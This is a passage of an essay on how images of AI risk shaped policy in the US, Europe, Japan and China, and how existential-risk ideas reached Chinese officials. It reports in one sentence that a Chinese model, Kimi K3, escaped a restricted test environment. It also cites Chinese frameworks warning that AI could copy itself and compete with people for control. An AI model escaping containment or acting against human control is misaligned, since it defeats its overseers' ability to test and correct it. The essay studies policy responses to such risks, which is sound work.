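Images most clearly affected how much money or effort went into a problem when a few people could decide the amount. Musk and the couple behind Open Philanthropy could pay for AI safety research without persuading a legislature, and Sunak could redirect money his government had already promised. But members of Congress kept mentioning the asteroid films for years while NASA's search budget hardly grew.

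Policies usually took their form from whichever institution already had a suitable method. The NIH attached conditions to its grants, the European Commission adapted the rules for toys and lifts, and the White House accord used auditors and board committees, as large companies do to check their accounts. The main exception is the attention to loss of control in the European code of practice and SB 53. Legislators and drafters would probably not have singled out that danger without decades of work by people who feared extinction, but they encountered it as a technical term rather than a story.

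Images also influenced whom officials consulted. In Cambridge, talk of monsters led to a review board that included a nurse and a clerk. In Britain, warnings of extinction brought AI researchers and safety organisations into government. The outcomes probably differed because different people used the images. Vellucci wanted to take a decision away from Harvard's experts, whereas many of those who warned of extinction were experts, so officials who took them seriously asked them for help.

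Omissions are the hardest effect to attribute to an image, because every agenda leaves something out. The best evidence comes from comparing drafts, and two European examples show that neither concern about catastrophe nor concern about discrimination always displaces the other. In 2017 the European Parliament removed a warning about human survival and added a passage on discrimination. In 2025 the code of practice made loss of control a compulsory subject and discrimination an optional one.

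### When new evidence arrived

The NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA after new evidence proved reassuring. In 2026, new evidence about AI increased concern, and not only about American models. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how in August the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, escaped a restricted environment where the British institute was testing it.

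The difference is partly due to what researchers could test. Biologists could check whether a particular strain would survive in the human gut, and the result remained useful for as long as laboratories used that strain. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a reassuring test result soon goes out of date. The evidence about bacteria also addressed the main fear directly, whereas the incidents of 2026 confirmed only part of the warning about AI.

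The two cases also differ in how the evidence related to commercial interests. New findings about bacteria and the prospect of profitable medicines both favoured looser rules, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. In 2026 AI companies still had strong commercial reasons to release models quickly, yet six of them promised audits and Anthropic delayed a training run. These steps are harder to explain by self-interest alone, although the companies also needed to reassure the public.

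Greater concern did not always produce stricter rules. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. Trump was still calling AI safety concerns a "hoax" in September, the month of the White House accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*.

### Comparisons between camps and countries

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the manifestos of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR on four dimensions: the future each promotes, the social order and values it assumes, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much power over the outcome it attributes to people. The three differ sharply over who should decide. MIRI relies on governments acting together, Andreessen on entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR on communities that have had little say in technology so far.

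On the last dimension, Oldenburg and Papyshev fault all three for treating the future as fixed. MIRI expects extinction unless governments intervene, while Andreessen expects prosperity as long as they stay out. DAIR, which criticizes AI's present harms, rejects the idea that technology follows a set course, but it expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities force a radical change in research and its funding.

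The criticism that these manifestos treat the future as fixed is too strong, because each one explains what people could do to change the outcome. Their common weakness is that they present only one course of action as workable.

Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that such stories narrow the choices governments consider. The ten cases give that worry limited support. The AI laws and agreements mostly consist of testing, disclosure, audits and incident reporting. These measures are much less restrictive than the halt MIRI wants, but more restrictive than Andreessen would like.

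One text per camp is also too few to show what its members think. Many people who fear extinction supported SB 1047, which would have let companies keep building larger models. DAIR's text is a research philosophy that includes how researchers should credit and pay the communities they work with. It covers how DAIR does research more than which laws critics of present harms want. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and say they do not know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other route. They suggest interviewing the people involved, which could produce testimony from decision-makers.

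In a 2022 study, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, they found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, placed it in a long history of technological progress, and treated uncertainty about its future as a reason for the state to lead. The governments imagined different kinds of AI development because their countries differed in culture, politics and economics. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that these visions could become hard for governments to abandon, because they would need returns on their investments and face pressure to keep their promises.

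Those documents date from before ChatGPT, so the study is now mainly useful as history. Since then, governments have remained committed to building AI, as one would expect from lock-in, but their rules have changed quickly. The United States adopted Biden's order, revoked it and then negotiated the accord within three years. Research has also shifted from national promises of progress to scenarios of hostile takeover, the subject of Bareis's 2026 article with Ackerl and Heil. A country's official strategy can also hide disagreement. For example, Bakiner found competing visions among the groups that responded to a single European draft law.

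### Robots in Japan

If the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition explains how people think about AI, we would expect people in countries with other traditions to think about it differently. Geraci uses Japan to make this case. In Shinto, *kami*, or sacred power, can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects as well as in gods. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies and workers offered flowers. In 1928 a golden automaton built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some visitors prayed to it.

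The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the potential for buddhahood". Geraci warns against making too much of this, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has that potential, and Mori did not think anyone could be sure that a robot would ever be conscious. Mori still differs clearly from Kurzweil, because he gives robots a place in the world as it already is.

Geraci's examples show that religion affected how some people in Japan talked about robots and welcomed them, but not that it affected how many robots companies bought. Japanese manufacturers were short of workers for much of the period when they adopted robots, and many large firms offered long-term employment, so their workers had less reason to see robots as a threat.

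The comparison with Japan also concerns factory machines, not superintelligence. In preparing for dangerous AI, the Japanese government has acted much like Western ones. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, when the group drew up a code of conduct for AI developers. It also signed the Bletchley Declaration and set up its own AI safety institute in 2024. Its tradition of friendly robots did not prevent these measures, though Japan may have taken them partly to align with its allies.

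### China's warning about human survival

China is a more important test, because its government is officially atheist and its companies compete with American ones. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

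The warning is a single sentence, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and military software that leaves commanders less time to think. But it was deliberate, since Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version on the journal's website, repeated it eleven days later.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Sheehan's view but cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a vaguer "burst" of intelligence.

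Qing Yuan compares AI to a fine horse that people have to learn to ride, and does not propose slowing it down. The essay recommends better tools for detecting risks, firm limits, more help for poorer countries, and cooperation that begins with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. It also attacks unnamed countries for restricting exports and forming exclusive clubs. The essay appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, so it may have been meant partly to support China's case for cooperation. After the meeting, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but the Chinese record gave few details.

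Diplomacy does not fully explain the concern, because Chinese regulators had been describing the danger for two years. The Straits Times reports that a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev's account of China, published a month later, is therefore incomplete, because they contrast Chinese policy with Western "frames of speculative existential risk".

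Other Chinese officials and experts give the danger a lower priority. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI that did not mention extinction. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that his greatest worry was deepfakes and influence campaigns that could upset social stability. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of AGI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

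In Chinese policy, "control" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford. When Xi spoke publicly in July 2026 about losing control of AI, it was not clear that he meant alignment as Western researchers understand it. Newsweek Japan's *「AI暴走」論、中国は共産党体制への脅威を懸念* reports that Beijing also fears AI could threaten the survival of Communist Party rule.

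### Whether the image travelled

In 1888 the British scientist Francis Galton pointed out that if two societies share a custom because one copied it from the other, anyone comparing cultures should count them as one case, not two. The same problem arises here, because there is good evidence that Chinese scientists and officials learned about existential risk from abroad.

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the idea from scientists to officials. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major laboratory, co-wrote a paper warning that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. The British mathematician I. J. Good had introduced the concept of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Gao had also briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership, on AI. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and the policy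 scholar Xue Lan joined Hinton and Bengio in a paper that mentioned human extinction. Yao had worked in American universities for thirty years. Sheehan explains that senior academics have more influence on AI policy in China than company executives do.

Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) finds that the extinction statement and the British summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though a less important one than economic growth. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials.

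Ordinary readers had access to the same ideas. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four American essays, including *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* and an essay by Dario Amodei probably each had more than a million readers in total. Of the articles and posts, 85 per cent described the essays neutrally, and only 43 per cent mentioned the rivalry between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news service translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out a paragraph naming the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

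Fear of AI has spread more easily than the proposal to slow its development. In September 2026 the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* reported the "doomsday warning" of three Anthropic researchers (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). It also attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. Chinese readers could take the danger seriously and still suspect that a slowdown would preserve an American lead.

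The warning reached China from abroad, so the Chinese case shows that people outside the Jewish and Christian tradition can find it convincing, but not that they would have come up with it themselves. Geraci describes belief in transcendent machines and uploading as "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". That may be true of the belief's origins in America, though his main subject was hope, not fear. Qing Yuan's warning is an argument about machines with unexpected goals. It involves no judgement, resurrection or chosen survivors, and since July 2026 readers in both countries have had real incidents to compare it with. The religious background therefore better explains how some Americans first expressed the warning than why people accept it.

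China has some stories about salvation too. The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that Marx had turned the biblical history of salvation into a secular one, ending in a classless society. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who thinks AI may lead either to communism or to the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which corporations hold most of the power. In his communist future, everyone's standard of living improves greatly, while in the *Cyberpunk* future a tiny minority achieves "machine ascension" and everyone else has only weak AI.

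A Chinese warning that predates contact with Western researchers would be a better test. Sheehan finds that leading Chinese scientists began discussing such risks publicly around 2020, six years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out.
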